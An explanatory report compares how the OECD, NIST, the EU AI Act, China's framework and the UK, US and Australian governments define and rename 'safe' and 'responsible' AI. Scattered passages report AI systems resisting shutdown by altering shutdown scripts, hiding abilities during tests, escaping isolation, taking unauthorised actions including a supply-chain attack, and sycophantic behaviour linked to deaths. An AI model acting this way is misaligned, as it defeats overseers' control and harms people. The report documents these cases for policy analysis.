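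| EU draft, 2021 | "human-defined" | "developed with" listed techniques |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | no mention |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| UN panel, 2026 | no mention | no mention |

The wording of the definitions largely supports Salvaggio. The phrase "human-defined" does not appear after 2021. References to design disappear, return in the EU's law (as Salvaggio notes) and disappear again. But the earlier definitions did not name developers either, so the human who defines an objective could equally be a customer typing a request.

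To explain its 2023 revision of the definition, the OECD gives the example of ChatGPT, whose objectives nobody programmed explicitly. The system acquired them during training, partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. If the definition had still required "human-defined objectives", a company might have argued that its chatbot fell outside the rules, and the old wording would then have protected the people Salvaggio wants to hold to account. The OECD also dropped "designed to operate with varying levels" because readers might think it described one system whose autonomy changes over time.

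A legal definition of AI determines what the rules cover, and other clauses determine who must obey them. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) leaves people out of its definition of AI, but defines "AI actors" separately and makes them accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the AI Act's definitions, also leaves people out of the definition of AI. It separately defines a "provider", who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and a "deployer", who uses it professionally.

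Salvaggio's criticism fits the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) better. The panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". The next lines mention "human cultural traces", the texts, images and code from which models learn, but this presents humans as a source of data, not as the builders. The panel has no mandate to prescribe policy, so it does not follow this definition with a list of duties. When it describes harm, the software is often the subject of the sentence. For example, it links "sycophantic AI behaviour" to severe mental health incidents, including deaths, without saying there who trained the systems to behave that way or who released them.

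Salvaggio goes too far in claiming that the people responsible are "effectively absent" from the report. The panel says that American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and it warns about the concentration of power in a few firms. Salvaggio also quotes the report's finding that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, and wants the next edition to start from that finding.

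Some of Salvaggio's own corrections also obscure what happened. The panel reports that AI systems in laboratory tests have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Salvaggio replies that models did not learn to lie and that developers prompted them in ways that allowed it. Developers do build the models and the tests, but if they wanted the models to obey and the models did not, readers need to know that too. Under the distinction between attributability and accountability, a company can be answerable for training and releasing a model even if it did not choose what the model did.

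### Who carries the burden of "responsible use"?

Many people who see harm in AI still believe that they can use it responsibly. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, call this middle ground untenable. Bender is a linguist and Muldowney a journalist, and their six problems are patterns that they notice when people defend it:

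- Defensiveness: users hear criticism of the systems as an accusation that they are bad people.
- Righteousness: defenders point to a real need, such as access to health advice, and treat doubts about the AI solution as indifference to the need.
- Whataboutism: critics eat meat and take flights, so they have no business complaining about data centres.
- Tone policing: strong criticism will supposedly put other people off.
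- Wishcasting: defenders cite a scientific success from someone else's field to justify quite different tools, because both go by the name "AI".
- Exceptionalism: the tools are dangerous for people in general, but the speaker knows how to use them carefully.

The first four complaints are about how people argue, and someone who argues in all four ways could still be right about a particular use. The last two matter more to the phrase itself. The UN panel lists AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins, among the benefits of AI in general, which is an example of what worries Bender and Muldowney about wishcasting. AlphaFold's success is little help in deciding whether a student should ask a chatbot for an essay.

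Exceptionalism shows how "responsible use" can shift responsibility to users, although Bender and Muldowney do not make that argument outright. Suppose a company sells a chatbot with a warning to check every answer, and an employer tells staff to use it but sets deadlines that leave no time for checking. If a false figure reaches a client, the employee has failed to use AI responsibly and takes the blame, despite having the least control over the system. The company that trained the model and the employer that set the deadlines have both met the literal requirements of "responsible use".

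Official texts can divide the burden differently. The OECD asks AI actors to build in safeguards against misuse, including unintentional misuse. The European Commission's page defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as misuse that may result from predictable human behaviour. A hurried employee skipping a check is a very predictable example. The page's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

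Bender and Muldowney ask how people who consider themselves careful could know that they are safe. The strongest answer is that some uses can be checked, so a careful user does not have to rely on a feeling of competence. For example, a historian who uses optical character recognition to turn a scanned letter into text can compare the two line by line. Bender and Muldowney accept this example. They call the technology useful for research and journalism, and advise people to stop grouping such tools with chatbots under the name "AI". The UN panel takes a similar view, saying that task-specific AI brings measurable benefits when the task is well defined, the data exist and institutions deploy it deliberately.

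Defenders of careful use can extend this argument to chatbots, since a translator who reads both languages can check a chatbot's draft as well as a historian can check a scan. The argument is weaker when users cannot judge the answer. According to the UN panel, about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness, and users often take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. Patients who ask a chatbot for a diagnosis because they lack medical knowledge would need that same knowledge to verify it.

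Checking the output also does not address harms that arise before anyone uses the program. Even if the draft is perfect, the translator has no say in how the company obtained its training texts, how it treats the workers who label its data or how much power its data centres use. Bender and Muldowney conclude that people should look for other ways to meet the need. A defender of careful use can reply that these are the company's duties under the OECD's guidance, and that one translator's refusal to use the program would not fulfil them.

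## How do governments define safe and responsible AI?

Most official texts on AI do not define "safe" or "responsible". Governments instead show what they mean through the harms they list and the practices they ask for, so two governments can sign the same statement and expect different things from it.

The oldest of the main texts is the OECD's 2019 recommendation, which contains the OECD AI Principles. OECD members last revised it on 3 May 2024, and 47 jurisdictions had endorsed it by then, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. In January 2023, the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, which a 2025 White House plan proposed to revise. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK Government.

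The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and a code of practice has supplemented its rules for general-purpose models since July 2025. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has issued guidance three years in a row, most recently the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The newest international statement is the declaration of the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. An Indian embassy's copy lists 89 endorsers, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* lists 91.

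| Text | Does it define the key word? | Harms it lists | Whom it binds | Evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | No, but AI should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks | Harmful bias; harm to human rights, labour rights and intellectual property | Nobody legally; governments make a political commitment | Traceable data, processes and decisions; risk management at every stage |
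| NIST framework | Yes, for "safe" | Harm to people, organisations and ecosystems | Nobody; voluntary | Tests and documentation, judged against limits the user sets |
| Bletchley Declaration | No | Everyday harms such as bias and loss of privacy; "frontier" harms from misuse and loss of control | Nobody legally | Safety tests, evaluations and openness about plans |
| EU AI Act | It defines "risk", but not "safe" or "trustworthy" | Harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | For high-risk uses: risk management, data checks, technical documentation and logs |
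| EU code of practice | It relies on the Act's definition of "systemic risk" | Four named large-scale risks, plus others the company identifies | Companies that sign it | A written safety framework and a report on each model |
| TC260 framework 3.0 | Not in its preface or principles | Technical flaws, misuse, and effects on society up to loss of control | Nobody directly | Measures matched to the grade of risk |
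| AI Impact Summit declaration | No | None | Nobody | None; it points to a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |

### What the words mean in each text

The OECD calls for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". The phrase applies "responsible" to people and "trustworthy" to systems, which is roughly the distinction that critics of the label "responsible AI" want. The OECD defines neither word, so readers have to infer their meaning from five principles. The principle on safety covers normal use, foreseeable use and misuse, and other adverse conditions. Its test of "unreasonable" risk is similar to the car industry's, but there is no recall authority to decide which risks are unreasonable. A later principle lists safety again, among human rights. A robot arm that injures a worker would be unsafe in both senses, but a system that threatens someone's personal security by revealing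 where they live is easier to call unsafe in the human-rights sense.

The 2024 revision made the OECD's safety principle more specific. People should now be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The revision also moved record keeping and risk management under accountability, so a named actor now has to do both.

NIST's definition of safety comes closest to the engineering one. It takes its wording from an international technical specification, in which a safe system is one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The framework lists safety separately from fairness and privacy among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A bank's loan model that wrongly refuses one ethnic group more often than another would therefore fail on fairness but still count as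 safe. NIST also does not specify how much risk is tolerable, so two banks could follow the framework, set different limits on wrongful refusals, and both report that their models are within tolerance.

The Bletchley Declaration uses "safe" and "safety" in three ways. Its opening calls for AI that is safe and links this to being "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", which makes safety a goal that includes all the others. Two paragraphs later, safety is one item in a long list, between regulation and human oversight. The next paragraph describes the "particular safety risks" of the most capable models as deliberate misuse and failures of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

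These differences affect what the governments promised. They affirmed "the necessity and urgency" of dealing with fairness, privacy and the other listed issues. They resolved to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, set an agenda of shared research and risk-based policies, and said that the developers of the strongest models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. Tasioulas's complaint that the declaration stretched safety to nearly all values fits its opening, but someone who read only the agenda could reasonably complain that it treats safety too narrowly.

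The New Delhi declaration has about three times as many endorsers as the Bletchley declaration and much less content on harm. It does not contain the words "safe", "safety", "responsible", "risk" or "harm". At Bletchley, governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of potential risks and how to address them, while in New Delhi they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". A government could endorse the New Delhi text without accepting that AI poses any particular danger. The United States, China and Britain backed both declarations. The New Delhi text is mainly about access to AI, and it covers training, energy use and affordable computing in more detail than the Bletchley text.

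### From a value to a record

When an official text leads to rules, it usually does so in five steps. Lawmakers start with a value, such as equality, and write it down as a principle for AI. They then decide which systems are risky enough to need rules, require a practice for those systems, and require a record that someone else can inspect. The New Delhi text mostly stops at values. The OECD gets as far as general practices, and NIST supplies detailed practices and records but no legal classes of risk. The EU Act has all five steps, and fairness illustrates how each one changes the original idea. Suppose the bank with the loan model operates in the EU.

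The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination, and recital 27 of the AI Act sets out a corresponding principle for AI. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties. Recital 27 repeats seven principles from the Commission's expert group, including "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". Under that principle, developers should avoid discriminatory impacts and unfair biases that EU or national law prohibits. Judges already know how to apply those laws, but tying the principle to them leaves out legal treatment that many people would call unfair. One example may be a model that marks applicants down for frequently changing jobs, as long as the rule doesn't work against a protected group.

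The next step is to classify the loan model by its use. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including judging a person's creditworthiness, so the model falls under the strict rules. The bank can know this in advance without arguing over what fairness means. But that entry covers only natural persons, so it doesn't apply to the same bank's model for scoring small companies. An owner who loses a business loan because of a biased score would have to rely on other law.

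Article 10 of the EU AI Act addresses fairness through requirements on data. The supplier of a loan model must examine its training and test data for biases likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The supplier must also take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. These requirements are useful because they give engineers concrete tasks. However, the Act does not define an unbiased result, and the usual measures of fairness can conflict.

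Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 800 in the first group and 600 in the second would repay. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. To approve 70 per cent of both, the bank would have to refuse 100 people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to 100 in the second who would not. The Act leaves the choice between equal accuracy and equal approval rates to technical standards, regulators, courts and, in the meantime, the supplier.

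Checking for bias can also require applicants to give up some privacy. A supplier cannot easily find out whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects as sensitive data. The Act allowed suppliers of high-risk systems to process such data for this purpose under strict conditions. The 2026 amendments extend the legal basis for some of this processing, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

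Finally, the supplier must keep technical documentation for ten years, including the measures used to check for potentially discriminatory impacts and dated, signed test reports. Authorities can demand to see these documents, whereas a principle alone gives them nothing to inspect. For credit scoring, however, the supplier carries out the formal assessment itself, without an outside body. The documentation may prove that someone checked for bias, but not that applicants were treated fairly.

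The bank also has two duties to the people the model affects. Before first using the model, it has to assess the effects on fundamental rights, including who is likely to be affected and how. If it refuses a customer on the basis of the score, the customer can ask for a clear explanation of the model's role and the main elements of the decision. These duties don't guarantee a fair decision, but the explanation gives the customer enough information to contest an unfair one.

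Most of this does not apply yet. The duties for listed uses such as credit and employment apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that EU negotiators postponed them so that the necessary standards could be ready first. Until then, ordinary discrimination law covers the loan model.

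### Sorting by use or by ability

The classification step largely determines what "safe" means in practice, because it sets which harms anyone has to look for. The EU Act classifies AI mostly by what people use it for. It bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring. From 2 December 2026, the 2026 amendments also ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The next category is high-risk uses, including those in education, employment, law enforcement and border management, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. The rules for those components apply from 2 August 2028. Some other systems, including chatbots, must meet disclosure requirements, and the Act leaves the rest largely unregulated. The 2026 amendments changed dates and details but kept this risk-based approach, as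 AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* confirms.

Sorting by use follows the engineers' advice to specify the context before judging the risk. A language model carries few obligations when a recruiter uses it to summarise emails, but it becomes part of a high-risk system when the recruiter uses it to rank applicants. However, a list of high-risk uses can leave out harmful ones. A chatbot that gives poor debt advice to thousands of people could do more damage than one bank's loan model, but debt advice is not on the list.

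General-purpose models fit the scheme badly because they have no single use, so the Act has separate rules for them. It classifies a model as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Computation is easy to count but is only an indirect measure of danger. A small model trained on biological data might help someone make a weapon and stay far below the threshold. The Bletchley governments' definition of the frontier covers this case because it includes narrow systems with harmful capabilities.

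The code of practice specifies what systemic risk covers. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has chapters on the same four. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion in deciding what qualifies. Large-scale discrimination could qualify, but unlike biological threats, it is not automatically included in the assessment.

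When a bank builds its loan service on a powerful general-purpose model, two sets of rules apply, each with a different official idea of acceptable AI. The model's developer mainly has to show that the model is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, while the bank has to check its lending decisions for bias. The rules can complement each other if the developer gives the bank the information it needs. Neither assessment can replace the other, even if both companies advertise the result as "safe and responsible AI".

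China's framework combines the approaches. It calls for grading risks by the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Scale matters because a harm that is rare for each user can still affect many people when a product is widely used, a problem that neither a list of uses nor a test of ability handles well. But combining the criteria requires more judgement, and a company may find it harder to predict its product's grade than to look the product up in an annex.

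The framework also has less legal force. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Chinese law scholar Wen Yuheng writes that regulators may follow it as a benchmark, but it is not mandatory. According to Wen, the 2024 version focused on flaws in AI and risks in its use, the 2025 version added wider effects, such as those on jobs, and the latest pays closer attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

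### Does acceptable risk make AI trustworthy?

Throughout the EU Act, an AI system counts as trustworthy enough if its risks are acceptable. Article 1 lists promoting "trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes, but the operative articles are about risk, which the Act defines much as engineers do. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires measures that reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". A system that meets the Act's requirements can go on sale.

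Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the EU has conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. They say this rests on a simplistic idea of trust, and that the law promises more than it can deliver. Their evidence is a review of research on trust in public institutions and their use of AI. People's trust in a welfare office's software, for instance, depends partly on how they regard the office, and a technical assessment of the software does not change that. The three scholars doubt that the EU can engineer trust in this way, and warn that people may trust systems that do not deserve it or distrust ones that do.

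Defenders of the EU's AI Act can argue that no law can make people trust anything, and that legislators need a standard that companies can meet and authorities can check. Engineers also define safety as acceptable risk. These points are a good defence of the Act as a safety law, but a weaker defence of the word "trustworthy", which the European Commission's expert group had used for systems that are lawful, ethical and robust. Risk assessment covers robustness well and lawfulness in part. It leaves little room for the ethical question of whether a welfare office should score its claimants at all, because the office can reduce the error rate to an acceptable level without considering that question.

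For most listed uses, the supplier initially decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the code of practice, companies also write their own criteria for accepting systemic risks, although they must justify them to the Commission's AI Office. Welfare claimants and loan applicants bear the risk in these cases but don't make the formal decision to accept it.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

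Comparing texts is harder still across languages. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. It appears twice on the title page of China's framework, where the official English has "AI Safety" in the document's title and "Cybersecurity" in the name of the committee that wrote it. The law firm Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* uses "security" in the title of the 2024 version, where the official English uses "safety". The translated title of a national standard in effect since November 2025 uses both words. It begins *Cybersecurity Technology* and continues "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services" (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). The framework's preface calls for AI that is *anquan* and controllable. When Xi Jinping used what appears to be the same phrase in July 2026, Tsinghua CISS, a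 security studies centre in Beijing, quoted an English version that read "secure and controllable".

The Chinese framework applies *anquan* to a broad range of AI risks. It covers false outputs, bias and poisoned training data, which would also fit in NIST's framework. It also covers threats to national security, and among the risks to computing infrastructure it lists "individual countries" that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. American officials, by contrast, regard their chip controls as a security measure.

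The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American group focused on technological rivalry with China, argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that the Chinese word *anquan* ("safety" or "security") blurs the line between dangers from advanced models, public safety and the security of the regime. It reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, set out six categories of AI risk in September 2026, beginning with political security. One of Chen's examples was a convincing fake of a senior leader that sets off unrest. SCSP also questions who would hold control when Xi calls for human control over AI.

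Despite the ambiguity, China uses the language of safety for more than censorship. The framework describes models that refused to shut down and altered the shutdown script, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems. It calls for common rules on catastrophic risks. The previous version drew on technical bodies, research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Scott Singer of Carnegie saw "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking in a pledge whose English version promised "AI safety and security". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) agreed that dialogue was worth pursuing but cautioned that the search for common ground should not hide differences in how China views AI.

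The Chinese word *anquan* can mean both "safe" and "secure", which makes joint statements easier to agree on but harder to interpret. The Bletchley statement called for "safe" AI and the New Delhi statement for "secure" AI, but much of that change may disappear in Chinese. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments avoided the word in the names of their new arrangements, which SCSP gives as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents". Officials still have to decide what counts as an incident. A model that escapes from a laboratory's test environment would be an obvious candidate for both governments. Chen's fake video of a leader would be a harder case, because Beijing could treat it as an attack on national security while Washington could leave it to the platform that carried it.

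## What happened when governments changed the words?

Between February 2025 and May 2026, Britain and the United States renamed three public bodies that had "safety" in their names. Australia kept the word. In December 2025 it funded a new AI Safety Institute, but gave up the binding rules it had proposed under a policy programme called "safe and responsible AI". The dates of these changes are known, so readers can compare what officials did before and after each one.

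### Australia's ten guardrails

The Australian government opened its "Safe and responsible AI in Australia" consultation in June 2023. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals, and heard from another 345 people at online town halls.

The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, published in January 2024, reported that almost all submissions wanted the government to act on the harms of AI. They broadly agreed that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough for systems capable of causing harm, but industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer groups and academics more often wanted new ones. People who answer a consultation are not a cross-section of the public, but the government reached a similar view, writing that existing laws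 probably did too little to prevent harms.

*Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources in September 2024, called the regulatory system "not fit for purpose" and proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings. Developers and deployers would have to test their AI systems before and after release, tell users and authorities how they made and used the systems, and take responsibility for managing the risks. The government could add these duties to existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that other laws would refer to, or pass a single AI Act with its own regulator.

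The paper's glossary has 19 entries, including "watermarking", "end user" and "large language model". It defines accountability as being answerable for one's actions and "potentially sanctionable", which is close to the strict sense of the word. It doesn't define "safe", "responsible" or the phrase in the title, so readers had to infer the phrase's meaning from the guardrails, which also left a lot open. For example, the glossary defines testing as a check that a system "exhibits expected behaviours" in suitable test cases. A program that screens job applications could pass such a check and still rank women below equally qualified men if no test case compared the two.

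Still, the guardrails would have changed who had to look for the problem, and when. Suppose an employer in Melbourne buys that screening program, which the government has classed as high-risk. Under the guardrails, the developer would have had to test it before selling it. Under existing law, a rejected applicant can complain of discrimination, but only after the harm and only if she finds out about it. The department itself acknowledged that many Australian laws place duties on the businesses that use AI and not on those that develop it, and mostly deal with harm after the fact.

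The government abandoned this approach in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. The plan, as quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called this a "major reversal". Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote that the government had given business what it wanted, though it also seemed to partly meet the unions' demand that workers be central to the introduction of AI. Startup Daily reported that the government had also dropped a planned advisory body for which it had set aside money in 2024.

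The government argued that relying on existing law gave it the flexibility to respond as risks emerged. Its own 2024 paper gives this some support. According to the paper, businesses and regulators already know the existing laws, and a new AI Act could duplicate them. The paper also describes a binding standard that the online safety regulator registered under existing law in June 2024. The standard requires the riskiest generative AI services to assess and reduce the danger that people will use them to make material such as child sexual abuse images. So existing law can impose duties in advance, at least for the worst content.

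But the same paper had warned that even adding the guardrails to existing laws one at a time would probably worsen the gaps between those laws. The government ended up doing even less. It may have had good reasons to change its mind about the costs, but the gaps it had described in 2024 remained.

Australia got an institute with about A$30 million. Its tasks, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, include testing advanced systems, coordinating with regulators and supporting their responses to risk. This is useful work, and in May 2026 the institute agreed to share research with its British counterpart. But if the institute finds a fault in the screening program, its finding does not oblige anyone to fix it. By late 2026 the government was planning an AI safety regulator after all, which the ACTU welcomed. The regulator will need duties to enforce, and the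 ten guardrails are the most detailed list the government has published.

### Britain's change from safety to security

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. According to the government's account of the second day of the Bletchley summit, the launch announcement also mentioned tools to check training data for bias.

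In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. In the same announcement, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

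British critics doubted this. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute as saying he was "deeply concerned". Others saw an effort to please Washington. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's talk of unleashing AI and growing the economy closely resembled what the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, had just said in Paris. Kyle dropped "safe" but kept "responsible", calling the new name the next step in "responsible AI development".

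The institute's publications mostly support Hogarth. The UK AI Security Institute's list of blog posts goes back to February 2024, and no title or summary in it mentions bias, before or after the renaming. The early posts cover tests of models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and joint tests with the American institute. A list of titles can miss work that appears inside longer reports, and the institute had earlier counted biased outputs among the properties relevant to safety. But it seems to have done little public work on bias, so the government mainly gave up a stated aim rather than an existing programme.

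The promise still mattered because the institute had access to the strongest models before their release, which few other public bodies had. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other work. One scheme supports the development of solutions to discrimination, and another concerns AI assurance, the checking of systems that organisations adopt. As the letter describes them, neither scheme involves testing unreleased frontier models for bias.

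In other respects the institute's work is broader than its new name suggests. Besides deliberate misuse, Kyle's letter covered risks that come "from the models themselves", and these have since become a large part of what the institute publishes. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. It later published an inquiry into why the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted an attack through the software supply chain. Nobody had told the model to do this, so an engineer would call it an accident.

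The UK AI Security Institute also kept studying some of AI's effects on society. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has a chapter on political persuasion, emotional dependence and the use of AI agents in finance. In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4 per cent did so daily. When an AI companion service went down, users of a large online forum posted at more than 30 times the usual rate, and many described withdrawal symptoms.

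The institute also studied false political beliefs, a subject that Fortune (2025) had reported it would drop. People who researched political issues with a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to almost exactly the same extent as people who used an ordinary internet search. The institute cautions that other studies have found otherwise. Its experiments on persuasion were more concerning, since the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

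The report limits this work to effects closely tied to what models can do, leaving out "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". The limit isn't strict, because in February 2026 the institute described a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity in common office tasks. Someone who knew only that it was called a security institute would not expect it to study office work or loneliness.

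### What the United States removed

In 2024 the American AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to study their models. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, said that "safety is essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation", according to NIST. The following February, Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios (2025) reported that the administration was including the institute in its mass dismissals of recently hired federal staff. Most of the institute's employees were recent hires because it was so new.

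In March 2025, NIST sent a new version of its standard agreement to the institute's research partners, a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. It told the scientists among them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, Biometric Update reported. The change followed President Trump's order against "ideological bias" in AI. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the change raised questions about how political priorities might shape NIST's evaluations of powerful systems.

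The three deletions probably had different effects. A laboratory that tests whether a model can help make a weapon can call the work evaluation, measurement or national security and continue it. Research on whether a model treats black and white patients equally is harder to rename, particularly when the administration regards some of that research as the bias it wants to remove.

In June 2025 the American institute itself became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At least some of its earlier work continued. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In July 2026 the two institutes, both renamed by then, published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models. The method was similar, but the choice of a Chinese model fitted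 an administration that thinks of AI as a race.

NIST renamed the consortium last. It announced the new name in late May 2026 and said the group would now concentrate on "AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups on measurement and evaluation, according to The National (2026). Membership had grown from about 200 organisations to about 280. It is hard to tell whether the renaming changed anything, because it was already unclear what the consortium was doing, as FedScoop observed.

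These renamings also affected the terms governments use with each other. In November 2025 Australia planned to join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By February 2026 the network had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### The Pentagon's version of "Responsible AI"

The American military kept the phrase "Responsible AI" and changed what it required. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war (the Trump administration's name for the defence secretary) signed a memorandum on AI strategy. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* presented it as a way to extend the American lead in military AI. One section of the memo is headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", followed by "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

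That section of the Department of War's memo (2026) gives instructions for buying AI but does not define responsible AI. The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 90 days to make tests of a model's objectivity a main criterion for purchases, and 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. They also had to bring all existing guidance on AI into line with the memo. The department's strategy for responsible AI dated from 2022.

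There is a serious argument for the second condition. In a democracy, people may reasonably think that elected governments and courts should decide what the military can do, and that a software company's terms of service should not overrule them. On this view, a responsible supplier leaves the decision to officials accountable to the public. The same clause set off a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted to keep some limits on military use.

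However, the law does not settle whether a system is reliable enough for a task. Suppose a model identifies vehicles from the air and mistakes one ambulance in 50 for a military truck. Its developer might want to forbid using it to choose targets until the error rate falls. An "any lawful use" clause would remove that restriction from the contract, leaving the department to find and manage the problem through its own testing.

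Other parts of the memo make that less certain. The secretary lists testing, evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use, and creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department is to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. The secretary tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" between a model and human aims.

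The memo also uses the vocabulary of accountability. Each of its seven leading projects must have a "single accountable leader", who reports progress every month. These leaders answer for speed and results, and the measures the secretary orders include how quickly a project puts AI into use and how much people use it. The memo does not ask the leaders to report errors or injuries, so an official could do everything it asks in the name of responsible AI without counting either. Other military rules may require such reports, and the board cannot waive statutes.

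### Government control without the word

In June 2026, the Trump administration, which had mocked hand-wringing about safety, began to decide who could use the strongest models. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy (2026) explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, then design a framework under which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to be covered.

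Ten days later, the government acted without waiting for the framework. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using the new Claude Fable 5. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations because of pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

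Critics with different politics concluded that the voluntary system was a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it "involuntary". The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) in effect said the same, and added that the administration had reportedly completed the framework in August and declined to publish it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a series of interventions in individual companies "without clear rules".

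Keeping a model off the market because it could help people break into computer systems is a safety measure under the engineering definition, whatever officials call it. It is also much stronger than anything the American institute did when it had "safety" in its name, since the institute tested models by agreement with their developers. Anyone judging American policy by its vocabulary in early 2025 would have expected weaker safety measures.

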